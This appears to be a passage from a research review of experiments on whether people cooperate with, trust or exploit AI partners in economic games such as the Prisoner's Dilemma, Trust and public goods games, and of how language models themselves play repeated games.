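Both figures are uncertain. The difference in expectations, 59% against 52%, was not statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.14), but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in the AI's favor to 21 points against it. If the true difference were 21 points, distrust would account for about 11 of the 13 points. The difference between 71% and 54% was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.029), and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.06. On its own, the Prisoner's Dilemma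 experiment would be weak evidence for exploitation.

The calculation also assumes that people report their expectations honestly. Someone who has just defected on another person may prefer to say "I thought they would defect too", and may feel less need for that excuse with a machine. If so, people exploit humans more often than they admit, and the calculation overstates how much worse they treat the AI. People cooperated about as often whether they predicted before or after choosing, but they could still have given false predictions to excuse their choices. This is less of a problem in the Trust game, because the second player already knows that the first player cooperated and cannot claim to have feared defection.

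Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, asked 402 people to choose a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma and predict their partner's. They labeled each partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or of no gender. People cooperated in 52% of games with humans and 49% of games with AIs, not a significant difference. But 40.6% of defections against AIs were exploitative, meaning that the person expected the partner to cooperate, compared with 29.5% of defections against humans (p < 0.0001).

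Exploitation rose from about 14% of all choices with human partners to 21% with AI partners, nearly the same increase as in the 2021 experiment. Distrust, or defection by people who expected their partner to defect, fell from about 34% to 30%, whereas in 2021 it had risen.

Asking people what they expected their partner to do revealed distrust of partners labeled male. People cooperated with 40% of these partners, compared with 59% of those labeled female. When they defected on a "male" partner, 82% of the time they said they expected him to defect, compared with 51% for a "female" partner. Similar distrust of AIs should also have shown up in people's answers.

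After their ten-round group game, Mutzner and colleagues had participants play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and predict the partner's move. They found no effect of the AI label, and only around 10% to 20% of participants exploited the partner under either label. This is a weak test of how people treat an AI, because the partner was described only as another member of the group, and at most one of the three other members was labelled as an AI.

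### Why fear of retaliation cannot explain these results

The partner cannot retaliate against the second player's choice in the Trust game or the last choice in the Reciprocity game, because those choices end the games. Unless people are carrying over habits from repeated interactions, the exploitation in these games must come from the AI label or something people associate with it.

People may exploit a declared AI because they feel less guilty about it, rather than because they expect it not to retaliate. In the Reciprocity game, participants felt less guilt after exploiting an AI than after exploiting a person. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may also see no sacrifice to return when a machine cooperates. They may think a cooperative person weighed their own interests against someone else's and gave something up, but see a cooperative machine as merely pursuing the objective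 its designers gave it.

This account fits the Trust game, where people were as willing to rely on an AI as on a human but much less willing to repay it. It could also explain why the gap in the 50-round experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues seemed to open only after the first round. Yasseri and colleagues similarly conclude from the research on exploitation and guilt that people can respond to what a partner does without feeling obliged to reciprocate.

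The idea that people treat machines as outsiders explains the pattern less well. In earlier experiments with the same games, people cooperated less with members of other groups mainly because they expected them to cooperate less. The participants here expected about as much cooperation from AIs as from humans.

### Expectations of ChatGPT and other language models

Karpus and colleagues collected their data in 2019 and 2020, before most people associated "AI" with chatbots. Dvorak and colleagues later found clearer signs of distrust towards ChatGPT. In their Stag Hunt, where nobody can gain by exploiting a cooperator, 70% of participants cooperated when ChatGPT decided for the other person and 76% when the person decided. In their Trust game, 62% trusted ChatGPT and 74% trusted a human.

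Both Stag Hunt experiments found a 6-point gap, but the 2021 experiment had about 100 people in each group, too few to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. In both versions of the game, a selfish player should cooperate if they think their partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

The Trust results conflict. First players in 2021 trusted the AI slightly more than a human, and the margin of error is too small to include a 12-point drop. The descriptions of the AI may explain some of the difference, since the 2021 participants had heard about an AI with human-like sensitivity to outcomes, while the later participants had seen examples of ChatGPT's writing. The side-by-side choices in the later experiment may also have contributed.

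People's distrust of ChatGPT was partly justified. It always cooperated in the Stag Hunt, but in the Trust game it often returned little when someone trusted it.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an experiment with a different kind of game. In April 2024, 72 students played a contest in which three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. Tied winners split the prize. A player who expects the others to average 50 should choose a number well below that, but the others can reason the same way and go lower still. If everyone follows this reasoning all the way, they all choose zero.

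The students' average choice was 29 against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The number choosing zero rose from 3 to 11. Six of those eleven explained that the models could reason their way to zero. Four said they expected the models to cooperate, with everyone choosing zero and sharing the prize. One student expected the models to cooperate at least with each other.

Both models had actually chosen 50. Anyone who chose a lower number beat them, so overestimating the models cost the students nothing.

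The evidence for the word "cooperation" in the paper's title comes from only four students. The students had also completed all their games against people before they played against the models, so practice may have lowered their later choices. Without the one session in which the matching game against people came first, the difference in averages shrinks from 6 to about 4 and is no longer significant. The increase in zeros was somewhat more robust, from 5.6% to 16.7% of choices (p = 0.066).

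The students' explanations are still useful because they point to two different ideas of a language model. Both lead to the same choice in the number game, but they imply different behavior in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that reasons its way to the equilibrium will defect, while a model that tends to cooperate can be exploited. If half the participants hold each idea, their average expectation may be close to the average for a human partner, even though hardly anyone thinks of the machine as human.

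The two ideas might also produce different expectations in a repeated game. A participant who thinks the model is clever could expect it to cooperate because it foresees retaliation, and to retaliate for the same reason. A participant who thinks the model is simply friendly might expect it to forgive everything. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students played each contest once and learned the outcomes only at the end, so their answers are not evidence either way.

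### No gap in one round, a large one over several

In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had laboratory participants play both one-shot and fixed-length repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Some played with other people and some with an artificial agent that behaved like a human and acted on behalf of one. In the one-shot games, participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person. In the repeated games, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent than with a person, and more likely to defect on it while expecting it to cooperate.

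In an earlier working paper, *The “Human Factor” in Prisoner’s Dilemma Cooperation*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2021) trained an AI to mimic the choices of people in previous sessions. They balanced the sessions for gender, altruism and reasoning ability, and paid participants for accurate predictions. Cooperation in the repeated games ranged from 60% to 80% between people, but only from 20% to 40% with the AI.

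People cooperated much less with the AI than with a human from the start, even though their initial expectations of cooperation did not differ significantly between the two. Some of the gap in later rounds could be due to the AI's reaction to earlier ones, since an AI that mimics people may defect after its partner does.

The cooperation gap appears only where retaliation is possible, and there it appears from the first round. This looks like what would happen if players based their choices on whether they expected their partner to reciprocate. Retaliation matters even when players know the number of rounds, because a partner who plays like a human will usually cooperate until near the end if the player does too.

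Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues concluded in 2021 that people lacked empathy with the machine rather than fearing it. Participants started with similar expectations of human and AI partners, which is evidence against fear. They also gave emotional reasons for their choices less often when they played with the AI, which fits a lack of empathy but fits believed reciprocity equally well. If lack of empathy were the main cause, the one-shot games in the 2025 paper should also have shown a gap between human and AI partners.

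The empathy explanation could still hold if people treat the start of a repeated game as the start of a relationship and care more about starting well with a person. Also, the size of the gap in 2021 may not apply to the 2025 comparison, because one paper describes an AI trained to mimic people and the other an agent acting for a person.

### Why the one-shot results differ

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma gap was 13 points in the 2021 experiment by Karpus and colleagues, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 27. It was 7 points in the much larger experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, and a non-significant 3 points in the one by Bazazi and colleagues. If the true gap is about 7 points, an experiment that puts different people in each group needs about 800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Few laboratory experiments are that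 large, so a finding of no difference does not rule out a small gap.

Chance cannot explain all of the differences between the results. The gap in the Trust game was more than 40 points, which is large enough to detect with fewer than 800 people. Second players in the Trust game knew that the AI had cooperated, while players in the Prisoner's Dilemma had to guess. People who are unsure about their partner have a reason to defect on humans too, so the AI label can make less difference.

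The artificial agent in the 2025 paper acted for a person, so cheating it meant cheating that person, whereas participants in the main 2021 experiments were not told who would receive the AI's earnings. This difference might explain why exploitation was weaker in the later one-shot games. But ChatGPT also acted for a person in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, and people still cooperated with it less.

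Participants in the laboratory study played one-shot and repeated games in the same session, which may have changed how they approached a single round. Each Mechanical Turk worker, by contrast, played only one game. As recently as 2026, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* described it as unclear why people behave differently towards humans and machines.

### What "I expect it to cooperate" leaves out

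A yes-or-no prediction doesn't show how likely a player thinks betrayal is. In the 2021 Trust game, 43 first players expected their human partner to betray them, yet 23 of them trusted the partner anyway. This can be rational because, with those payoffs, trusting is worthwhile if the chance of repayment is above 43%. Someone who puts it at 45% should predict betrayal and still trust. Confidence ratings help with this problem, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they did not differ significantly between human and AI partners.

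A more precise probability would still leave out how the partner would respond to defection. The Trust game ends if the first player defects, so first players in effect estimated only how the partner would respond to cooperation. They trusted the AI about as often as a human (55% and 56%), so they apparently did not think an AI was less likely than a human to return a favor.

That response could be decisive in the repeated games, but Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues don't account for it when they measure exploitation as defecting while expecting cooperation.

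## Whether people think the machine will answer defection

Few researchers have asked people directly whether they expect a machine to retaliate. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments in which researchers reveal to participants how the machine plays or give the partners a way to punish.

The ideal experiment would pair some people with a machine and others with a human, both known to follow the same retaliating strategy. Both groups would then expect the same response to defection, so any difference in cooperation would come from whether the partner was labelled a machine or a human. Nobody seems to have run exactly that experiment, but several researchers have run parts of it.

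### A partner who may be a computer

Kreps and colleagues explained in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) how selfish players could rationally cooperate even when everyone knows the number of rounds. If a player suspects that the partner might always play tit-for-tat, a selfish partner gains by imitating tit-for-tat, because defecting would reveal her selfishness and end the cooperation. As the last round approaches, she has less future cooperation to lose, and eventually she defects. Players may therefore cooperate early on even if nobody is committed to tit-for-tat, as long as they suspect that someone might be.

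Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested this theory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by giving participants a real reason for the suspicion. In two of the four groups, participants knew there was a chance that their partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat. Every participant made 200 choices.

| Group | Games | Chance that the partner was the computer |
|---|---|---|
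| Strangers | 200 one-shot games | None |
| Partners | 20 games of ten rounds | None |
| Computer0 | 20 games of ten rounds | 0.1% |
| Computer50 | 20 games of ten rounds | 50% |

If a partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, a player does better to cooperate until the partner defects, and to defect in round ten regardless, than to defect throughout, provided the chance of meeting tit-for-tat is at least 13%. With payoffs scaled so that a round of mutual defection is worth 0 and a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1, a player who defected on a cooperator earned 2.67 and the cooperator lost 1.33. Over ten rounds, the more cooperative plan therefore earns 9 more than constant defection against tit-for-tat, and 1.33 less against someone who always defects. A 50% chance of meeting tit-for-tat is well above the threshold, and a 0.1% chance is far below it.

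According to the summary by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the Computer50 group cooperated significantly more than Partners and Computer0, which did not differ significantly from each other. Strangers cooperated least. By the end of the session, the three groups that played ten-round games cooperated more than 60% of the time in round one and less than 10% in round ten, much as the theory predicts.

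A substantial chance of meeting a machine raised cooperation, but merely mentioning a computer, as in Computer0, made no clear difference. The word "computer" evidently doesn't make people less cooperative when they also learn that the computer returns cooperation and punishes defection.

Beliefs may not explain the whole increase. In round one, before anyone had seen the partner move, the Partners group cooperated more than Computer50. Computer50 cooperated more only in later rounds, when about half of the partners really were playing tit-for-tat, so the way those partners played may explain some of the increase. The experiment was also small, with only 14 people in the Partners group.

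The theory has had mixed success. Cox and colleagues (2015) let players see how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment, which should have removed the uncertainty the theory relies on. According to Embrey and colleagues, cooperation rose instead of falling. Cox and colleagues explained this with a simpler model in which people guess the partner's strategy and plan to play tit-for-tat up to some round, without reasoning about what the partner thinks of them. In that model, what people do still depends on how they believe the partner responds.

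Andreoni and Miller also found that Strangers kept cooperating at a steady rate through 200 one-shot games, and inferred that many people are simply altruistic. They had no group with a 50% chance of meeting a human committed to tit-for-tat, so their experiment shows that expected retaliation matters, but not whether people treat a retaliating machine worse than a retaliating person.

### Robots known never to forgive

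In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed this uncertainty by telling participants that their partner was a computer playing grim trigger, quizzing them on what that meant, and showing them the computer's next move before every choice. Believed reciprocity should therefore have been 1 until the participant first defected.

Each player earned 75 points for mutual cooperation and 30 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator 15. The break-even calculation for grim trigger implies that a selfish player should cooperate when the chance of another round is above 0.5 and defect when it is below. Each participant played 24 supergames, four at each of six continuation probabilities. The table gives expected earnings and first-round cooperation at some of these probabilities for 100 students, 149 Mechanical Turk workers, and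 another 101 students who mostly played longer games.

| Chance of another round | Points for always cooperating | Points for always defecting | Students | Mechanical Turk | Students, longer games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83 | 123 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 125 | 140 | over half | over half | nearly half |
| 0.7 | 250 | 190 | 76% | 74% | not played |
| 0.85 | 500 | 290 | not played | not played | 78% |

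People clearly responded to the threat of retaliation. Students' first-round cooperation with the robot was 10% when the continuation probability was 0.1 and 76% when it was 0.7. Using earlier experiments in which people played each other, Duffy and colleagues estimated that the same change in probability would raise cooperation from about 46% to 56% among beginners, and from 16% to 63% after 25 supergames. The students may have cooperated more with a machine that was certain to retaliate than people usually do with humans whose strategy they have to guess, although the estimates come from different experiments with different participants.

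About a quarter of participants nonetheless defected in round one when the continuation probability was 0.7, giving up an expected 60 points. At 0.85, 22% defected, giving up an expected 210. These defections count as exploitation, since the robot was certain to cooperate. Neither explanation of the machine penalty accounts for them, because the players knew that the robot would retaliate, and someone who felt no guilt and only wanted points would have cooperated.

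Many participants also started by cooperating and defected later. In theory they had no reason to switch, because the chance of another round never changes, so cooperation that is worthwhile in round one is still worthwhile in round five. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", in which people guess which round will be the last and defect in it to try to collect 120 points. Among the first group of students, 78% switched from cooperation to defection within a supergame at least once, as did 69% of the Mechanical Turk workers. The behavior became more common with experience.

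A participant who defects against an AI partner after several rounds of mutual cooperation may think the game is about to end, even if they firmly believe the machine retaliates. Researchers could mistake this for a belief that the machine is harmless. If they ask only about the partner, they will miss the drop in how likely the participant thinks another round is.

Other choices look like mistakes. More than half of each group cooperated at least once after triggering the robot's permanent defection, when cooperating could only lose them points. Over half of the first two groups cooperated at a continuation probability of 0.4, where defecting would have earned about 15 points more. Duffy and colleagues attribute much of this to inattention, and people who did better on a test of reflective thinking made fewer such errors. Only 1% to 3% of each group made the best choice every time.

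All the partners were robots, so nobody knows how many of these participants would have defected on a human committed to grim trigger. Duffy and colleagues chose robots partly so that concern for the partner would not affect the results. This assumes that such concern doesn't affect how people play against robots, which is reasonable for their purpose but is in dispute here.

### Algorithms that imitate people or maximise profit

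In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,847 people online, each of whom played ten supergames against one of three kinds of opponent: other people, an algorithm that imitated people, or an algorithm that maximised its own earnings. Participants knew which kind they faced but not its exact strategy.

To imitate people, the algorithm picked a random person from the human group at the start of each supergame. In each round it chose among the moves that person had made in the same situation, or in the most similar one available. The profit-maximiser learned by trial and error against this imitator.

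Mutual cooperation paid 90 points each and mutual defection 40. A lone defector earned 120 and a lone cooperator nothing. Against a partner who is certain to play grim trigger, cooperation pays once the continuation probability reaches (120 − 90)/(120 − 40), or 0.375. But that figure ignores what a player loses by cooperating with someone who turns out to be a defector. Blonski and colleagues used a stricter threshold that includes this loss:

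d ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S) = (30 + 40) / 120 ≈ 0.583

The formula can be understood by considering a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect unconditionally. At a continuation probability of 0.583, that player expects to earn the same from either strategy. At higher probabilities, the player expects to earn more from grim trigger.

The same reasoning applies at other continuation probabilities. The second column of the table shows how sure a selfish player must be that the partner plays grim trigger and not unconditional defection. The remaining columns show participants' first-round cooperation, excluding their first three supergames.

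| Chance of another round | Confidence needed | With humans | With the imitator | With the profit-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 92% | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 56% | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 14% | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The imitator is the best comparison between machine and human partners in these experiments, because it played much as people did and participants knew that it imitated people. They still cooperated with it less than with humans, by 15, 23 and 11 percentage points.

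Doubts about retaliation don't seem to be the main cause of this gap. If they were, the gap should be small when the continuation probability is 0.4, because the game is then so likely to end that retaliation hardly matters. Even against a partner certain to play grim trigger, a selfish player earns only about 3 points more by always cooperating than by always defecting. But the gap was 15 points at 0.4 and no larger at 0.85, where a defector loses far more to retaliation.

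It isn't conclusive, because the people who cooperate at 0.4 are mostly not selfish. Someone who would feel somewhat bad about defecting might be nearly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so even a modest fear of retaliation could be enough to make them cooperate. Participants may also have expected the imitator to open with defection more often than a person would. Blonski and colleagues asked about beliefs only after the last supergame, and their questions covered only the opponents' goals and what type of opponent the participant had faced.

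In theory, nobody should cooperate when the continuation probability is below 0.583, and everybody should when it is above. People's behavior was closest to this prediction when they faced the profit-maximiser. First-round cooperation rose by 48 points across the threshold with the profit-maximiser, compared with 37 with the imitator and 29 with humans.

One reason is that the profit-maximiser followed the threshold exactly, although nobody had programmed it to. It never cooperated in the first round at 0.4 or 0.55 and always did at 0.85. Participants who met only defection in the shorter games soon stopped cooperating. Another reason is probably that the formula leaves out goodwill. People often cooperate with each other below the threshold, but they have less reason to cooperate with an algorithm whose only declared aim is profit.

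However, the better fit comes entirely from the low end. At 0.85, where the theory predicts full cooperation, people cooperated less with the profit-maximiser than with humans, even though it opened with cooperation every time. They also exploited it, averaging 87 points a round to its 56. Defecting on a cooperator puts the defector 120 points ahead, so the 31-point gap means participants did this in at least 26% of rounds.

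People who played against the profit-maximising algorithm earned 87 points a round, only slightly less than the 90 they would have earned from steady mutual cooperation, so it cannot have punished them severely. Some of them may have discovered that it did not retaliate when they defected. The comparison with humans cannot isolate the effect of the label, because the algorithm differed from human partners in both its declared aim and how it played.

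### When partners can punish and reward

Researchers can also change the partner's power to retaliate. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), 1,988 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round and got back 0.4 of every token they contributed to the common pool.

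Every player was human, but in some groups the researchers told each participant that the other three were computer programs. In some versions of the game, participants could pay 4 tokens after each round to take 12 from another player or give them 12. A player gained 12 tokens by keeping all 20, and a single punishment would cancel that.

The table shows how many fewer tokens people contributed when they thought their partners were machines.

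| What participants could do after each round | Machine penalty in tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See the group total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but the gap between supposed machines and supposed humans closed only when both were available. With supposed machines, people contributed 1.8 tokens more when both were available than when only one was (p = 0.025). With supposed humans, they contributed 1 token less, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap may therefore have closed partly because contributions among supposed humans fell, and the interval still allows for people contributing up to 2.3 tokens less with supposed machines.

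The result for punishment alone does not fit well with the idea that people exploit machines because they expect no retaliation. When punishment was possible and would have been expensive, people contributed more, but the increase was about the same for supposed humans and supposed machines. However, participants may have doubted that a program would spend 4 tokens to punish them, and Makovi and colleagues did not ask about this. Actual punishments were rare, at 2% to 4% of opportunities.

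People's reactions to rewards are the clearest sign that beliefs about reciprocity mattered. When only rewards were available, people who thought they were playing with machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if to test whether they would continue. People who thought they were playing with humans kept contributing about the same amount. When punishment was also possible, the difference disappeared, perhaps because testing had become riskier. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

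The partners in this experiment were human under both labels, but people who believed the others were machines contributed less and gave out 47% of possible rewards, compared with 73% among those who believed the others were human. Because their partners believed the same thing, they also met less generous behavior, which would have widened the gap between the labels. Nobody knew the partners' strategy in advance. The experiment shows that the label matters when all the partners are supposedly machines, but it cannot separate a weaker sense of obligation from a weaker expectation that partners would reciprocate.

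In a version where only one or two partners were supposedly machines, people contributed as much as they did in all-human groups. Mutzner and colleagues also found that the label had no clear effect in groups with a single AI.

### Asking about both moves

None of these researchers asked participants how likely the machine was to cooperate if they cooperated and how likely if they defected. Nobody seems to have asked this in a published experiment with an AI partner, although a small or recent one could easily have gone unnoticed.

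Gill and Rosokha asked people about other people's whole strategies in *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2020) and again in their 2026 paper. Asking the same questions about an AI would give an estimate of how much people expect it to reciprocate.

Experimenters could also ask participants before each choice how they think the partner would respond if the participant cooperated, and how it would respond if the participant defected. Participants make only one of these moves, so only one answer can be checked against what the partner does next, but experimenters could pay them for getting that one right. The questions draw attention to retaliation and may change how people play, so experimenters would need some participants to play without them to measure this effect.

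## How the partner's actual conduct changes the response

People can also learn how a machine treats defectors by playing against it. In a long game with a partner who always cooperates, they eventually discover that defecting goes unpunished, and a selfish player would then defect on a human as readily as on an AI. The effect of an AI's conduct is easier to interpret when people meet a new partner in every round, because no partner can retaliate.

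### A machine that keeps every promise

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 students at five Chinese universities played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each round with a different partner. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to the other. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10.

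The AI partners ran on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Wang and colleagues created three personas by changing one paragraph of the prompt. They instructed the cooperative agents to care about the partner's payoff and feelings as well as their own payoff, and the selfish agents to care only about their own payoff. The fair agents were told to value both sides' interests but put their own somewhat first. No prompt specified which move to make or whether to keep promises.

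Half of the students learned at the start whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". The table gives the results for this half, with 144 students in each row.

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Promises the partner broke | Promises participants broke | Participants' cooperation, compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | |
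| Fair AI | 87.5% | 9.6% | 56.8% | 3.8 points lower |
| Cooperative AI | 81.1% | 0% | 68.2% | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish AI | 79.7% | 71.7% | 79.2% | 26.5 points lower |

Only the fair agents drew about as much cooperation as human partners did. People cooperated less with the cooperative agents than with humans, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52), even though these agents never broke a promise.

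Participants readily promised to cooperate with the agents. They agreed to cooperate and then did so in about 41% of rounds with humans, 38% with fair agents, 26% with cooperative agents and 17% with selfish ones (the share of rounds with an agreement multiplied by the share of promises kept). These differences are close to the overall gaps in cooperation, so people cooperated less with agents almost entirely because they broke their promises more often.

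Participants broke their promises to the cooperative agents more often than to humans or fair agents, even though they rated the cooperative agents most trustworthy. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the cooperative agents at 2.4, the fair agents at 1.5 and other humans at −0.6. Distrust therefore doesn't explain why the cooperative agents did worse than humans.

Self-interest doesn't explain this either, because people kept their promises to humans most often, even though they gained more by breaking those promises. Defecting gained a participant 10 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperated and 30 more if the partner defected. Given how often each kind of partner kept its promises, breaking one's own gained about 19 points with a human, 12 with a fair agent and 10 with a cooperative agent.

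Fear of retaliation by the same partner cannot explain these results, because nobody met the same partner twice. However, participants may have thought the ten machines were copies of a single program that remembered how they had behaved. The prompts did give each agent the results of its earlier rounds. Someone who suspected this might have been more careful with an agent that sometimes defected than with one that never did.

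The experiment also had no human partners who always cooperated, so people might have exploited such a human just as much. The other half of the students, who knew only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", provide some evidence on this. They cooperated 6 points less with the cooperative agents than with humans, with a 95% interval from 3 points more to 16 points less. Being certain that the partner was a machine may therefore have increased exploitation, although the two halves came from different cities and the students who were not told could often guess what their partner was.

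The Trust game that Karpus and colleagues ran is a better comparison, because the partner had already cooperated under both labels and people still repaid the AI far less often than the human. People may sometimes exploit any partner who always cooperates, but that result shows that they exploit a cooperative machine more than a cooperative human.

### Whether the broken promises helped

According to Wang and colleagues, the fair agents succeeded because they resembled people. They were willing to cooperate but ready to stop if others did not cooperate in return, a pattern researchers call strong reciprocity. When the agents broke a promise, their written reasoning usually expressed a fear of being exploited or of ending up with less than the partner.

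But participants could hardly have observed this reciprocity. Both players chose at the same time and then parted, so an agent could withdraw cooperation only from someone it expected to defect. Broken promises were also rare. Agents agreed to cooperate in 87.5% of rounds and broke 9.6% of those agreements, so the average participant saw fewer than one broken promise over the ten-round game. If broken promises occurred at random, about two in five participants saw none.

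Wang and colleagues also found that human cooperation first rose and then fell as agents broke more promises, but they fitted this curve to all three personas together. The cooperative agents broke no promises, the fair agents mostly broke a few, and the selfish agents broke many more, so the curve largely repeats the comparison between personas. To test whether occasionally breaking a promise increases cooperation, an experimenter would have to give every agent the same persona and messages and vary only how often it broke its promises.

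Another weakness of the comparison with the fair agents is that Wang and colleagues ran those sessions in Xi'an and the sessions for the other three groups in the table in Kunming. In one of the two Xi'an sessions, 78% of participants were women and the average age was 25. In the Kunming sessions, 46% to 64% were women and the average age was 20 to 22. Some of the fair agents' success may be due to these differences in participants. The sessions with cooperative agents and those with human partners both took place in Kunming, so the evidence that people exploited the cooperative agents is stronger than the evidence that fairness prevented exploitation.

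Results from the students who were not told about their partners give some support for the fair agents. The human and fair-agent sessions for these students both took place in Xi'an, and cooperation differed by only 2 points.

Even so, "overcoming" the machine penalty is a strong term for a difference that was not significant. The 95% interval for the 3.8-point gap runs from 5 points more cooperation with the fair agents to 13 points less. A 13-point penalty would be as large as the one Karpus and colleagues found in their one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants also broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to humans, but the fair agents made up for this by reaching more agreements.

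### What participants thought everyone else did

Wang and colleagues' main explanation is that the fair agents established cooperation as a social norm. After the game, participants guessed how often the others in their group had cooperated, and earned 10 yuan if they were right. People who had played with fair agents gave the highest guesses, above even those who had played with humans. Those who had played with cooperative agents were split. Some expected others to return the agents' cooperation, and some expected others to exploit it.

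These guesses predicted a participant's own cooperation better than anything else in the survey, including ratings of the partner's fairness and intelligence. This could be because norms guided behavior, or because people assumed that others had acted as they did. The participants made their guesses after ten rounds of play, so someone who had defected throughout had a reason to say that most people defect.

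People with AI partners were especially likely to guess in this way because all ten of their partners were machines, so they had never seen another participant make a choice. People in the human group had watched ten other participants play and break nearly half of their promises. That alone could explain why they guessed lower than the fair-agent group.

People's guesses about how often others cooperated also don't fully explain the difference between human and machine partners. Among people who thought that others cooperated 40% to 60% of the time, those with human partners cooperated significantly more than those with any of the three kinds of agent. The fair agents may have drawn as much cooperation as humans because people paired with them expected more cooperation, which offset a remaining tendency to cooperate less with machines.

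A full norm also includes what people think they ought to do, which Wang and colleagues did not ask about. They could have tested their explanation more directly by truthfully telling some participants that most people in an earlier session had cooperated with the machine. If cooperation had risen among those participants, this would have shown that the norm was a cause of cooperation and not just correlated with it.

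### One machine among three people

In Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game, neither the bot's label nor its strategy (giving everything, giving nothing or matching the group) made a detectable difference. They attribute this to the feedback, which showed only the group's total and so diluted the effect of the bot's contributions. Replacing a bot that gave everything with one that gave nothing would lower the total by 100 tokens out of a possible 400. Participants typically gave about 40 tokens each, so the total could drop by a similar amount if two or three of them gave nothing.

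The statistical analysis may also have understated the bot's influence. It adjusts for how much the others gave in the previous round, which presumably includes the bot's own contribution. People gave more when others had just given more, so a generous bot could raise contributions by raising the previous round's total, and the adjustment would remove that effect from the estimate for the bot's strategy. But the unadjusted averages also overlapped, so the effect cannot have been large.

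Makovi and colleagues found a penalty when all three partners were supposedly machines, even though participants saw only the group total. Hiding individual contributions is therefore not enough to remove the penalty, and the presence of other people in the group probably matters as much as the feedback.

In the single Prisoner's Dilemma that followed, nearly half of the participants expected cooperation and cooperated, and about a quarter expected defection and defected. About two-thirds of participants cooperated if their group had included a matching bot labelled as an AI, compared with about half if the matching bot had been labelled as a human. Each of these two proportions is based on roughly 40 people, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

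Unlike Wang and colleagues, Mutzner and colleagues asked participants both what others had given and what others thought one should give. The median answers were 41 and 46 tokens respectively, and barely differed between labels. People with an AI in the group agreed slightly less that they had adjusted their behavior to what the group expected (p = 0.031). This was one of many survey questions, so the result is weak evidence that people felt less obliged.

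### How language models play against each other and against programs

Language models differ greatly in how they play repeated games, so what people learn from an AI partner's conduct depends on the model. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both from 2023 or earlier, were more cooperative than people and especially forgiving towards partners who defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 exploited its partners unless they always cooperated. A person who had practised on GPT-3.5 would have had good reason to expect a chatbot to forgive defections.

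*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes ten-round games between GPT-4, several other early models and simple programs. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after a single defection it never cooperated again, even with a program that cooperated in every later round, a strategy known as grim trigger. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. It became more forgiving when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

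Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) measured strategies more directly in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times after each possible outcome of the previous round. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The middle columns of the table show how often each model cooperated. The last column shows what a player who always defected would earn per round in a very long game, calculated from those figures.

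| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After both defected | Points for always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 42% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | about 0% | about 100% | about 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 56% | 2.7 |

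(The approximate figures for GPT-5 follow from Pal and colleagues' description of its strategy as lying between two standard ones, which agree on those moves.)

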